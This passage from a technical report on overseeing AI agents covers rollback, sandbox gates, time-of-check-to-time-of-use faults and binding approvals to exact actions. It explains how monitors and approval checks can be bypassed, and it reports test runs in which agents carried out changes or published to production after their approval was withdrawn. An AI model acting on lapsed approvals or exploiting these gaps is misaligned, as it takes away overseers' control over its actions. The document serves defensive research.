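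Developers also have reasons besides safety to let agents undo actions. When Guo and colleagues let a game-playing agent return to earlier points, it scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of the gain came from something other than going back, because an agent whose game paused for snapshots but that couldn't return to them also outscored the agent without snapshots.

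Branches are safe to discard only if they have sent nothing out. If five branches each email the supplier and the system keeps one, the supplier still has five emails. Planarian therefore denies a new branch access to any remote service that can only compensate for changes rather than undo them. A branch can keep its access if the service supports branches of its own, as some databases do.

### The output-commit rule

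Researchers who study crash recovery have long dealt with the boundary between what can and cannot be undone. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues define the outside world as the devices that cannot roll back. Examples include a printer, which cannot take back a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has handed out. Before sending any output, a system must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent the output, whatever fails afterwards, a requirement known as the output-commit problem.

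Suppose an agent decides to order 20 chairs, emails the supplier and crashes. The system restores a snapshot from before the decision, and this time the agent decides on 30. The supplier now has an order for 20 chairs that the restored agent has no record of. If the system had saved the agent's state after the decision but before releasing the email, the restored state would include the order for 20 chairs.

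Saving the inputs can achieve the same result. Elnozahy and colleagues describe systems that store each incoming message before the program processes it, then replay the messages after a crash. This works only if the program behaves the same way when given the same inputs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a system running an agent must also save the model's replies.

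Oversight needs a stronger rule than crash recovery does. After a crash, everyone wants the system to return to the state it had reached, so it is enough to save that state before releasing the output. But a reviewer who rejects an agent's work wants the system to abandon that state, so the output has to wait until the state is saved and everyone who could reject it has decided. Crash recovery delays the output by roughly the time needed to write to a disk, while oversight delays it by the length of the review, which might be a second for a model and a day for a person.

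The rule also limits rollback after a release. Once the supplier has the email, restoring a snapshot from before it was sent would leave the agent unaware that it had placed the order. The system should either refuse such a rollback or pair it with a compensating action and tell the agent what happened.

### Building the rule into a sandbox

A sandbox can let the agent work freely on copy-on-write files while sending all outgoing traffic through a gate, which can pass, hold or refuse each request. It also keeps passwords and access tokens outside, and the gate adds them to approved requests. If the agent finds a way around the gate, a request it sends to a bank, for example, will lack a valid credential, and the bank will refuse it.

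An ordinary container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, holds back only some of an agent's actions. As miclchen points out, it keeps the agent away from the user's own files, but an agent with a Gmail connection can still send emails from inside it.

Holding traffic is difficult when the agent needs a service's real response to continue. An agent that books a flight, for example, may need the booking number before it can write the itinerary. Mohammadi and colleagues let bookings run at once, because bookings can be cancelled, and return the provider's real confirmation. They hold emails at the gate and tell the agent only that the message is queued. Some services make the choice easier by offering a provisional hold that expires unless the customer confirms it.

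The wording of that notice affects what the agent does next. If it leads the agent to treat the email as sent, the agent may send a follow-up that refers to it, which will puzzle a recipient who hasn't received the first email. When the notice makes clear that the email is pending, the agent has to plan for both approval and refusal. If the agent assumes approval and the reviewer refuses, it may have to redo everything that depended on the email.

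Reads can also have effects. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain private data. Opening a single-use link uses it up. A series of web searches can reveal what a company is planning. DeltaBox has an option to skip the full snapshot after read-only commands, which made up 77% of the checkpoints in a typical run. It skips the snapshot only when every command is on a list of known safe ones, such as text search, and none writes its output to a file. This rule is sensible for a local disk, but a gate cannot treat a web request as harmless just because it only retrieves information.

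Rolling back the sandbox does not necessarily remove what the agent read from its context. Planarian keeps the agent's conversation history so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. If the agent opened a file of passwords before the rollback, the passwords remain in its context and could appear in a later message. The gate has to account for everything the agent has read, including in discarded attempts.

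Restoring a snapshot can also cause an agent to repeat an action. If an agent pays an invoice, crashes and is restored to a snapshot from before the payment, the invoice will appear unpaid and the agent may pay it again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports a survey of 12 major agent frameworks, none of which ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. It serves the same purpose as Gray's sequence numbers. The restored agent must send the original key, so the system must store that key outside the state that is rolled back. The bank must also support such keys, which the sandbox's designer cannot arrange alone.

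*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that keeps its record of external effects when it restores a snapshot. When it creates a new branch from a snapshot, it discards any pending actions and checks the agent's permissions again. Without this check, a permission revoked since the snapshot could become valid again.

### Redesigning the tool

Instead of improving the sandbox, a developer can change the tool so that fewer of its effects are irreversible. An email tool can create drafts, a calendar tool can mark events as tentative, and a deletion tool can use soft deletion, which hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period.

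miclchen imagines a recruiting agent whose work produces 8 draft emails, 3 tentative interviews, 5 proposed changes to candidates' records and a Slack message. A reviewer sees these 17 items together and can approve, edit or reject each of them. The agent also wants to delete a candidate's file, and that request waits separately for explicit approval. miclchen guesses that reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes. Nobody measured this, and the testers in Anthropic's study, who rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 prompts, are a reason to doubt that people would read every draft. A batch does at least let the reviewer see that two emails contradict each other, which separate prompts might hide.

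The same approach works for files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes and uses snapshots to correct mistakes. Its designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. Staging file changes offers a third option, but it doesn't help with actions such as sending an email.

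Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that soft deletion had been extended to the API after the PocketOS loss. The commit point for permanent loss is now two days after the request instead of the moment of the request. A monitor that takes 30 minutes would use about 1% of that time.

The changelog does not announce narrower tokens or separate storage for backups, though customers had raised both subjects. In the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked about the arrangement that let an agent delete a database together with its backups, and another customer wished for keys with a limited scope. A reply mentioned the two-day grace period, which helps only if someone notices the deletion within that time.

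Recovery also has to work when a customer needs it. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer describes accidentally deleting a development database and reattaching its volume to a service. Railway's tool listed the volume as ready, but the volume still had a deletion date and the customer could not browse its contents. This is one report, and the customer may have missed a step, but an operator who relies on a reversal window should practise using it before an accident.

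The waiting period can also block legitimate work. The customer in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. That request is reasonable from a person who is sure, but if the programming interface offered the same option, an agent with a sufficiently powerful token could use it to delete a volume immediately, as before. A forced deletion would need a separate approval or a credential that the agent does not hold.

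## Why can a check pass and the action still go wrong?

In the example that ended the first section, a supplier payment passed a blocking check but went to the wrong account because somebody changed the supplier file before the payment tool looked up the account number again. Security researchers described this kind of fault, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), in the 1970s.

### A file name that comes to point elsewhere

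*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces work on this fault back to two operating-system security research projects from 1976 and 1978. Its standard example is a Unix program that runs with the administrator's rights but works for an ordinary user. The user names a file, and the program should write to it only if the user could do so without the program's help. The program therefore checks with the operating system whether the user may write to the file and, if so, opens it.

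The permission check and the step that opens the file both refer to it by its path name, and the operating system looks up that name afresh each time. If someone redirects the name to the system's password file after the check has correctly approved the original file, the program writes the user's data into the password file instead. It can do this because it has administrator rights.

Bishop and Dilger show that this can happen only if the program relies on an earlier check for some interval and an untrusted user can change what the file name refers to during that interval. If only trusted users can alter the folders on the path, the same code is safe.

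The accident with 48,000 files also involved names that led somewhere unexpected. As far as the published accounts show, though, the junctions had pointed to the live project all along, so a check that followed them would have found the danger. In a TOCTOU fault, even a perfect check can pass, because the target changes between the check and the action.

### The classical remedies

One remedy is to tie the check to the object instead of its name. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number that keeps referring to that file even if the name later points to a different one. If the program checks the file and writes to it through the same descriptor, it writes to the file it checked.

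Binding doesn't work for every check, however. Dean and Hu (2004) point out in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* that a user's right to open a file also depends on the folders along the path, and a descriptor carries no information about those. They describe combining the check and the use in a single operation, such as a version of the "open" call that succeeds only if the ordinary user has permission. The operating system runs each call as a unit, so nothing can change between the check and the use. Without such a call, the separate permission check is so unreliable that the macOS and FreeBSD manuals said it "should never be used".

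Databases and web services offer a third remedy, the conditional update. The service gives each record a version number, and a program updating the record sends back the version it read. If the record has changed since then, the service rejects the update. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, trace this to a database method called optimistic concurrency control. They list current forms of it, including the If-Match header in web requests and the resourceVersion field in Kubernetes, which manages software on clusters of machines.

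For the supplier payment, binding makes the tool send exactly the account number that the check approved, so the money cannot go to an unchecked account. But if the supplier has changed banks since the check and a colleague has entered the new number, the payment goes to the old account. A conditional update would refuse this payment, but the bank cannot apply the condition because it does not know the version of the company's supplier file. The company's own payment system would have to check the version and block changes to the record until it had sent the order.

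A TOCTOU fault can occur without an attacker. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a stale check led to an outage at the cloud provider that October. Several independent workers update the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, by applying successive plans. Before starting a plan, a worker checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. One worker was unusually slow, and another had applied a much newer plan to DynamoDB's main regional address by the time the slow worker reached it. The slow worker overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, and the address stopped working. Customers could not open new connections through it for nearly three hours.

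The workers made each change in an atomic transaction. That did not help, because the plans had been compared earlier, outside the transaction. If each update had been conditional on the current plan being older, the service would have rejected the stale update.

### How agents widen the gap

Two consecutive calls in an ordinary program are usually far less than a second apart. An agent takes longer because it has to send what it observed to a language model and wait for an answer before it acts. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time from screenshot to mouse or keyboard action for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23, though ten desktop tasks on one machine give only a rough estimate.

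A blocking monitor protects against bad decisions by the model, but it also raises the risk that the world changes between the agent's observation and its action, because it makes that gap longer. If the agent looks at a page, takes 6.5 seconds to choose an action and then waits 1.5 seconds for a verdict, it acts on information that is eight seconds old. If a person takes an hour to approve the action, the information is an hour old, and the approval itself may be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

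Locking the data while the model runs would stop the data from changing. That is practical for a database operation that takes less than a millisecond, but colleagues will not want to be locked out of the supplier file for several seconds each time an agent evaluates a payment. A shopping site won't freeze its prices for a visitor's agent.

There is little research on this fault in agents so far. Rashidi placed only two of 39 papers on execution security in this category, and noted that work on outside tool servers describes the same race condition in different terms.

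### The target-binding condition

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault formally for agents that use a web browser. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and $s_u$ its state when the agent acts. Let $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ be what an action $a$ refers to in state $s$, which may be an element on the page or a value such as a price. The fault occurs when

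$$s_c \neq s_u \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

A check can pass and the action still go wrong if the page then changes so that the same action has a different target. Changes that leave the target the same don't cause this problem. If an advertisement refreshes at the bottom of the page, for example, "click Buy" still refers to the same purchase.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than \$600. The agent reads a price of \$500 and decides to click "Buy", so $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c)$ is a purchase at \$500. While the model is producing that decision, the price rises to \$700. The button looks the same and is in the same place, but $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$ is a purchase at \$700. The agent clicks and spends \$100 more than the user allowed. The decision would have seemed sensible to a monitor that reviewed it before the click,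 because the \$500 price the agent had read was within the limit.

If the price had risen only to \$550, the condition would still hold, but the user would have got what they asked for. The condition holds whenever the target has changed, even if the change is harmless. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, the system needs the user's limit at the moment of purchase. Ideally, it would place an order to buy at no more than \$600, which the seller would refuse at \$700, but few shopping pages let a customer set such a limit.

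### Ten browser agents and a check before the click

The ticket purchase is one of nine test pages in DYNWEB, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built. They added five tasks on real websites, including Amazon and Yahoo Finance, and tested ten open-source agents. Some pages change their layout, so a pop-up might cover the link the agent meant to click. On others, the data changes, such as a price or the number of items in stock. In the remaining cases, something expires, such as a one-time password.

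All ten agents failed every case involving changed data or expiry. Seven also failed every layout case. The three that withstood layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's underlying structure, while the others click on screen coordinates. Coordinates have the same weakness as a path name, because something else can take over the position. One agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but still clicked on coordinates, and it also failed the layout cases.

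DYNWEB's test pages change on a schedule designed to expose the fault, so the results do not show how often ordinary browsing goes wrong. Some failures are also mild. On Yahoo Finance, for example, an agent fails if it reports a share price a few seconds out of date.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check, which they call pre-execution validation, immediately before each action. While the model is choosing an action, code in the browser records changes to the page's content and layout. If it has recorded a relevant change by the time the agent is ready to act, the system drops the action and alerts the user. The researchers tested this on a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases. With the check, the agent did not fail in any of the ten runs of each case. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

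The validation adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning. Interruptions are probably a bigger drawback than the delay. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, but they do not report how often the validator stopped an action that would have been fine. The validator also cannot make a slow agent faster. If a one-time password expires while the model is reasoning, the validator prevents a useless attempt, but the user still isn't logged in.

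A validator can also miss a change because it compares only what it records. Xu tested one that, just before the click, compares the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It stopped the agent in all 180 trials with a visible change or a new window, had no false alarms and took less than 0.1 seconds. It caught almost none of the changes to the page's underlying code that left the page looking the same. Watching the page's structure, as Jiang and colleagues do, could reveal many of those changes but would miss a window from another program, so a desktop agent needs both kinds of check.

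### Gaps between tool calls

An agent may also rely on something it read several steps earlier. For example, it might find a free hour in a calendar and book it two tool calls later. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark for such cases, TOCTOU-Bench, from 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They reviewed the tasks by hand and found that in 56 of them a later call depends on something read earlier still being true. The fault could occur in those 56 tasks, but their classification doesn't mean that anything changed or that the agent did something wrong.

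They tried three countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
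| Tool fusing | The system combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model does not run in between | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one environment |

The detector performs poorly because it uses only the tools' descriptions. The risk of reading a calendar and then sending a message depends on what the user asked for and what the message contains.

With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong also do not explain why only 12% of executed runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. The 95% reduction in the gap between check and action, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, is the stronger result.

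Fusing tools has a drawback that these figures don't measure. If the model doesn't run between the two calls, it can't judge what the first one returned, so the developer has to write the decision into the fused tool. That works for "buy if the price is at most \$600" but not for "book the hotel if the reviews sound good".

### Why a shorter gap is not a closed one

If changes are accidental, shortening the gap between the check and the action reduces the risk roughly in proportion. If harmful changes occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of $\Delta$ seconds is $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. A price that changes once an hour on average has a 0.18% chance of changing during Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds. Jiang and colleagues measured a remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds with pre-execution validation, which would reduce that chance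 to 0.004%.

This calculation assumes that the change happens independently of when the check runs. An adversary who can choose when to make the change needs only one long enough gap between check and action, so the average is then a poor measure of the risk.

Zheng and colleagues tested a program that reread a PostgreSQL record immediately before writing to it and checked that the action was still safe, but the check and the write were separate steps. When other programs changed records at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe. When the researchers placed changes between the final check and the write, 45.5% were unsafe, the same as with no check. A developer who tested only with random timing would have concluded that rechecking had solved the problem.

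Adding more checks does not solve the problem either. Dean and Hu proved that if no single operation both checks a file and opens it, and an adversary can act between any two steps, then no sequence of checks is safe. The adversary could swap files so that the program always checks the permitted file but always opens a different one, and comparing the results would reveal nothing.

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (2004) proposed a defence meant to make it very unlikely that an adversary could change a file between the check and the opening. In trials without the defence, the adversary won this race once in 1.5 million attempts on a Linux machine with one processor, but about 118,000 times in a million on a machine with two. The defence repeated the check and the opening $k$ times, so that an adversary had to win at least $2k+1$ races. If the races are independent and the adversary wins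 each with probability $p$, the chance of winning them all is about $p^{2k+1}$. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 7$, that is one in $10^{15}$. The following year, in a reply with the same main title, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) reported that an adversary who controlled the timing beat the defence in over 90% of trials on every system tested. The races were not independent, so multiplying their average odds did not give the real chance of success.

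Jiang and colleagues also tested their remaining gap of 0.13 seconds by timing page changes near the expected click. The fault occurred in two of 1,000 trials when the changes came at a fixed time and three of 1,000 when the time was random. They argue that a website cannot predict how long the model will take. This is reasonable, but the same kind of assumption failed for Dean and Hu. Even at these rates, an attack on a page visited by 10,000 agents would succeed about 20 to 30 times.

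Closing the gap completely would require support from the browser. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit an action with a condition, such as the identity of the button and a fingerprint of the relevant text, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. Browsers do not offer this yet.

### Which condition should the update carry?

Databases do offer it. Zheng and colleagues compared several conditions on 16 operations, such as granting a role or deleting an unused file. They paired changes that make an operation unsafe with changes that leave it safe. For example, before an agent publishes a data snapshot, the snapshot may fail validation, or someone may merely add an audit entry to its record.

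| Condition on the write | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record's version has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% |

The version condition is the easiest to add because it requires no understanding of the operation, but it also blocks the snapshot's publication because of an audit entry. A condition on the facts avoids this, but it depends on somebody listing the right facts. When Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that were not on the list, all five got through. In one, another job began using a file after the agent had read that nothing used it. The database recorded that use in a different table, so the file's version did not change and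 the version condition would have missed it too. The researchers fixed this case by making both operations acquire the same lock first.

The version number must also come from the original read, rather than from the model's proposal. When the condition used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. When the surrounding software saved the version number from the original read, no unsafe writes occurred. Larger models may copy numbers more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

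The wording of a refusal message affects whether the agent tries the unsafe action again. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and then read a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried again in 48.2% of cases. When the message named the failed condition and gave the current value, the rate was 1.6%. The database checks every retry, so the wording matters more for avoiding wasted attempts than for safety.

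### What a monitor's verdict covers

A monitor can fail in the same way as the Unix program. If an agent asks to run a script called "setup", the command is the same whatever the script contains, so a monitor that reads only the command has checked only the script's name. Reading the script helps, but someone, including the agent itself, may edit it after the check and before it runs. The script may also read a configuration file or fetch a web page that the monitor hasn't checked.

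Even a command's text can be misleading. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a strict rule that a command may run without approval only if the harness interprets every character exactly as the shell, the program that executes commands, will. The harness it describes does not yet fully meet this rule. Some commands run more than their text shows. For example, even a command that only reads information from a cluster can start a program named in a configuration file.

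*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often such hidden inputs change. For each of 20 public code repositories, Hossen chose a file that someone might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and listed the other files that would determine what the run did. Of 5,251 saved changes to the repositories, 542 altered the approved file or at least one of the listed files. In 296 of these (55%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed the change. These were ordinary edits by developers. Hossen chose repositories whose files depend on one another, so the share would be lower for self-contained scripts.

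The solution is again to tie the verdict to the exact content that was checked. The checking software can store a digest of every file the run is set up to read. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The software must then run the files from the copy it verified, because someone could change the originals after the last comparison. For a web page, the system can fetch the page once and give the same copy to the monitor and the agent, because the site may return something different if the agent fetches it again.

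Nobody can list in advance everything a long script will read, and some inputs, such as a live price, are useful only if current. In those cases, the monitor has to examine the effect as it leaves the sandbox. For the supplier payment, the monitor has to check the outgoing request, which contains the account number the bank will use, and forward exactly that request.

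## What must an approval cover, and when must it be checked again?

Suppose a finance manager has to approve the supplier payment before the agent can send it. There are three reasons her approval might not authorise the payment the bank executes. She may have approved a payment to a different account or for a different amount. She may withdraw her approval before the commit point. Or the facts she relied on may change, for example because a colleague blocks the supplier over a dispute.

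A withdrawal or a changed fact matters only if it comes between the approval and the payment, so both are TOCTOU faults. An approval for a different payment is wrong from the start, regardless of timing, so paying faster or rereading the supplier file would not prevent the mistake.

### Approvals that never covered the action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The makers have since fixed the faults. In 12 of the advisories, the product executed something outside what the approval named, displayed or recorded, and nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, one approval screen left out some of a command's arguments, and one permission for a particular machine also worked on another.

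In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to the approved script or a stricter policy. The vendors classified four of these five as TOCTOU faults, but none of the 12. Santos-Grueiro also cites the build tool Jenkins, which could rerun a script after someone had revoked its approval.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the 12-to-5 split is weak evidence about other products. It does show that a system can recheck every fact before acting and still execute something nobody approved. Most of the 12 fixes record or display more of the action in the approval, or compare the approved action with what is about to run.

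In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten toolkits for building agents and could test eight approval mechanisms for whether the approved call was the one that ran. Three passed, one passed unless another program could write to its stored sessions, and four let other code change the call after approval. A service that the agent cannot reach can prevent such changes by storing the approved call and executing its own copy.

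An approval should also work only once. In five of the audited mechanisms, restoring an earlier state of the run made a used approval valid again. The record that an approval was used has to be stored outside the state that the system rolls back, as with idempotency keys.

### What has to hold at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. It requires that, when a service makes a change, at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that change. A justification has up to five parts.

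| Part | What the service checks | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to permit this effect has done so, and the permission is still in force | The manager has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The supplier file is still the version she saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps that the action relies on have finished | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
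| Binding | The request matches the permitted effect in target, operation and content | The account and the amount are the ones she approved |
| Eligibility | This run of the agent may still act | Nobody has cancelled the task |

A policy can omit premises, dependencies or eligibility where an action doesn't need them, but it always requires a grant and a binding.

The agent first proposes an effect and names the approvals that might cover it. Trusted software collects the evidence as signed statements, directly from whoever controls each fact, and the agent cannot issue or alter it. A monitor called CommitGate then discards any approval with a missing or outdated part and selects a complete one.

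The manager could still withdraw her approval at this point, so the service that makes the change repeats the check in the same indivisible operation as the write, for example while it holds a lock on the record. If no approval passes this check, the service rejects the change.

### An approval that nobody gave

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates why with a support ticket. Approval 3 is given for a change to the ticket at version 7, and the ticket then moves to version 8. Approval 4 permits the same change at version 8, but the approval's owner later revokes it. Approval 3 remains in force, but it was given for version 7.

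| | Permission | Ticket version it was given for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | In force | 7 (out of date) |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | 8 (current) |

A service that checks each part separately would find a permission in force in approval 3 and evidence that names the current version in approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so the service would accept the change, even though nobody's permission to change version 8 is still in force.

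The mistake lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of available justifications and $S$ the set of required parts. The faulty service checks that every part is valid in some justification:

$$\forall s \in S\;\; \exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\; \mathrm{valid}(J, s).$$

Commit-time authorization requires a single justification in which every part is valid:

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}\;\; \forall s \in S:\; \mathrm{valid}(J, s).$$

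To enforce this, each signed statement carries the identifier of the approval it belongs to, and the service rejects any request that combines statements from different approvals. The same rule allows a change when one approval is out of date, as long as another is complete. If the owner of approval 4 had not revoked it, the change could go ahead even though approval 3 is out of date.

Santos-Grueiro built this case to test the design and reports no example from a deployed product. It could plausibly occur wherever one service stores approvals and another stores the records they refer to, because each service can return correct information about its own data.

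Santos-Grueiro's computer-checked proofs show that, in a model of the system, every committed effect has a complete justification. The proofs assume complete mediation, meaning that every effect must pass through the check, and they assume that the check and the write happen as one indivisible step. They also assume that the people or services issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier. The policy must list every fact that matters, and no proof can supply that list. For example, if the company forgets to require a delivery confirmation, the service will pay even if the goods never arrived.

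### Why telling the agent is not enough

A simpler approach is to tell the agent when an approval lapses and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change.

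| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some runs.

The first column is partly unfair to the models. In 22 of the 36 cases, nothing available to the agent could have revealed the change. In the other 14 it could have found out by reading the record again, yet unauthorised completions still ranged from 8 for GPT to 13 for Gemma. (Fable had 6 in the 11 such cases that its provider answered.)

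The notice worked well for the three stronger models, but only when it arrived in time. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has an approval step that pauses the agent, waits for a decision and then executes the call without rereading the record or the approval. In 23 test runs, the owner changed something during this pause, and LangChain still executed 28 writes that no longer had valid approval. The model could not have prevented this because it had no turn between the owner's change and the write. With CommitGate and a checking service added, the system refused all 28.

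Tests of an agent's finished work can also fail to show that it acted on a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix bugs with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published anyway in all 12 runs where the release service did not check the approval, and their code passed every test. In the 12 runs where the service did check, it blocked every attempt, after which the agents published to a staging site in 11 runs and stopped in one. Staging had its own approval, and the release instructions named it as the fallback, so agents without such instructions may recover less well.

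Santos-Grueiro also ran three customer-service tasks from the benchmark $\tau$-bench and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. The benchmark checks only whether the final database matches the expected one, so it gave full credit to 13 runs with unauthorised changes. A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not show that an agent respects approvals.

The delay is small compared with the seconds a model needs to choose an action. CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler program given the same evidence and policy. The whole sequence across an approval service and a separate record service took about 50 milliseconds.

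### The payment precedent

European Union rules already apply a similar principle to online payments, many of which require payers to prove their identity in at least two ways. For these payments, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to protect that information from tampering. Changing either the amount or the payee invalidates the resulting authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. The underlying legislation is being revised, and the Council adopted its first-reading position on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*.

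In agent terms, the rule requires exact binding and single use, but it does not make the code depend on the facts behind the payment. If the invoice turns out to be a duplicate, the code still works because the amount and payee are the same. A company that wants an agent's payment to depend on the invoice has to add its own check.

The exact amount of some purchases isn't known when the customer agrees to them. The European Banking Federation, an industry association, described a supermarket that weighs and substitutes goods at four in the morning, when the customer is offline. It argued that asking the customer to authenticate again would cause failed orders without adding security. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, answered that a card payment can go ahead if the final amount is no higher than the amount the customer agreed to. If it is higher, the bank must authenticate the customer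 again or decline the payment.

An agent's approval can set the same kind of ceiling, such as the \$600 limit on the plane ticket, so that only a higher price requires a new decision.

The European Commission also limits how often banks must ask payers to authenticate. Once a payer has authenticated to add someone to a list of trusted payees, or to start a series of equal payments to the same payee, the bank may skip authentication for later payments to that payee. It may also skip it for payments of up to €30, if those made since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total and the named payees. The rule does not mention the individual amounts, so an agent's batch approval should list each one.

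### What the approver sees

Binding an approval to an exact action is of little use if the approver misunderstands the action. Many approval screens show a description that the agent wrote. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, that creates the screen from the actual tool call instead. The screen lists every recipient and argument, and shows the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The user's phone signs a digest of the call, and the gateway executes its stored copy.

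In one study, 15 language models reviewed 23 requests that departed from the user's task and 11 harmless ones. In one example, an agent had added a second recipient to an email and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the gateway's screen. Across all the bad requests, the models refused 30% when they saw only the description and 98% when they saw the gateway's screen.

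They also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the new screen, compared with none before. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the flawed test used instead of real content. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

No people took part, so the results do not show how much a better screen would help a tired employee. It may not help an approver who relies on the agent's explanation. In simulations where the agent misdescribed its action, such an approver let through 54% of bad requests with either screen, but only 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. The 15 language models decided almost the same way with or without the explanation.

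The payment rule's short display may not be enough for other actions. In another simulation, 20% of bad requests got through when the display showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full screen. The harmful part of an email may be in the text or an attachment, so the approver has to see both.

ASU can also reduce repeated questions by letting the user tick "allow similar", which creates a limited permission for later calls. Under this permission, the amount can vary up to a cap and the text can vary up to a set length, but the recipient and the account number cannot change. The permission expires after a set time or number of uses. It helps if the user made the first decision carefully. For a simulated approver who often clicked without reading, it raised the success rate of one kind of misuse from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later calls.

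Approval fatigue is a reason to request approval less often, and limiting the number of requests can help. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven toolkits for such a limit, and none had one. ASU has several, but in simulations, about half the time, an agent that asked repeatedly still got an approval it should not have had.

### Approving the result instead of the request

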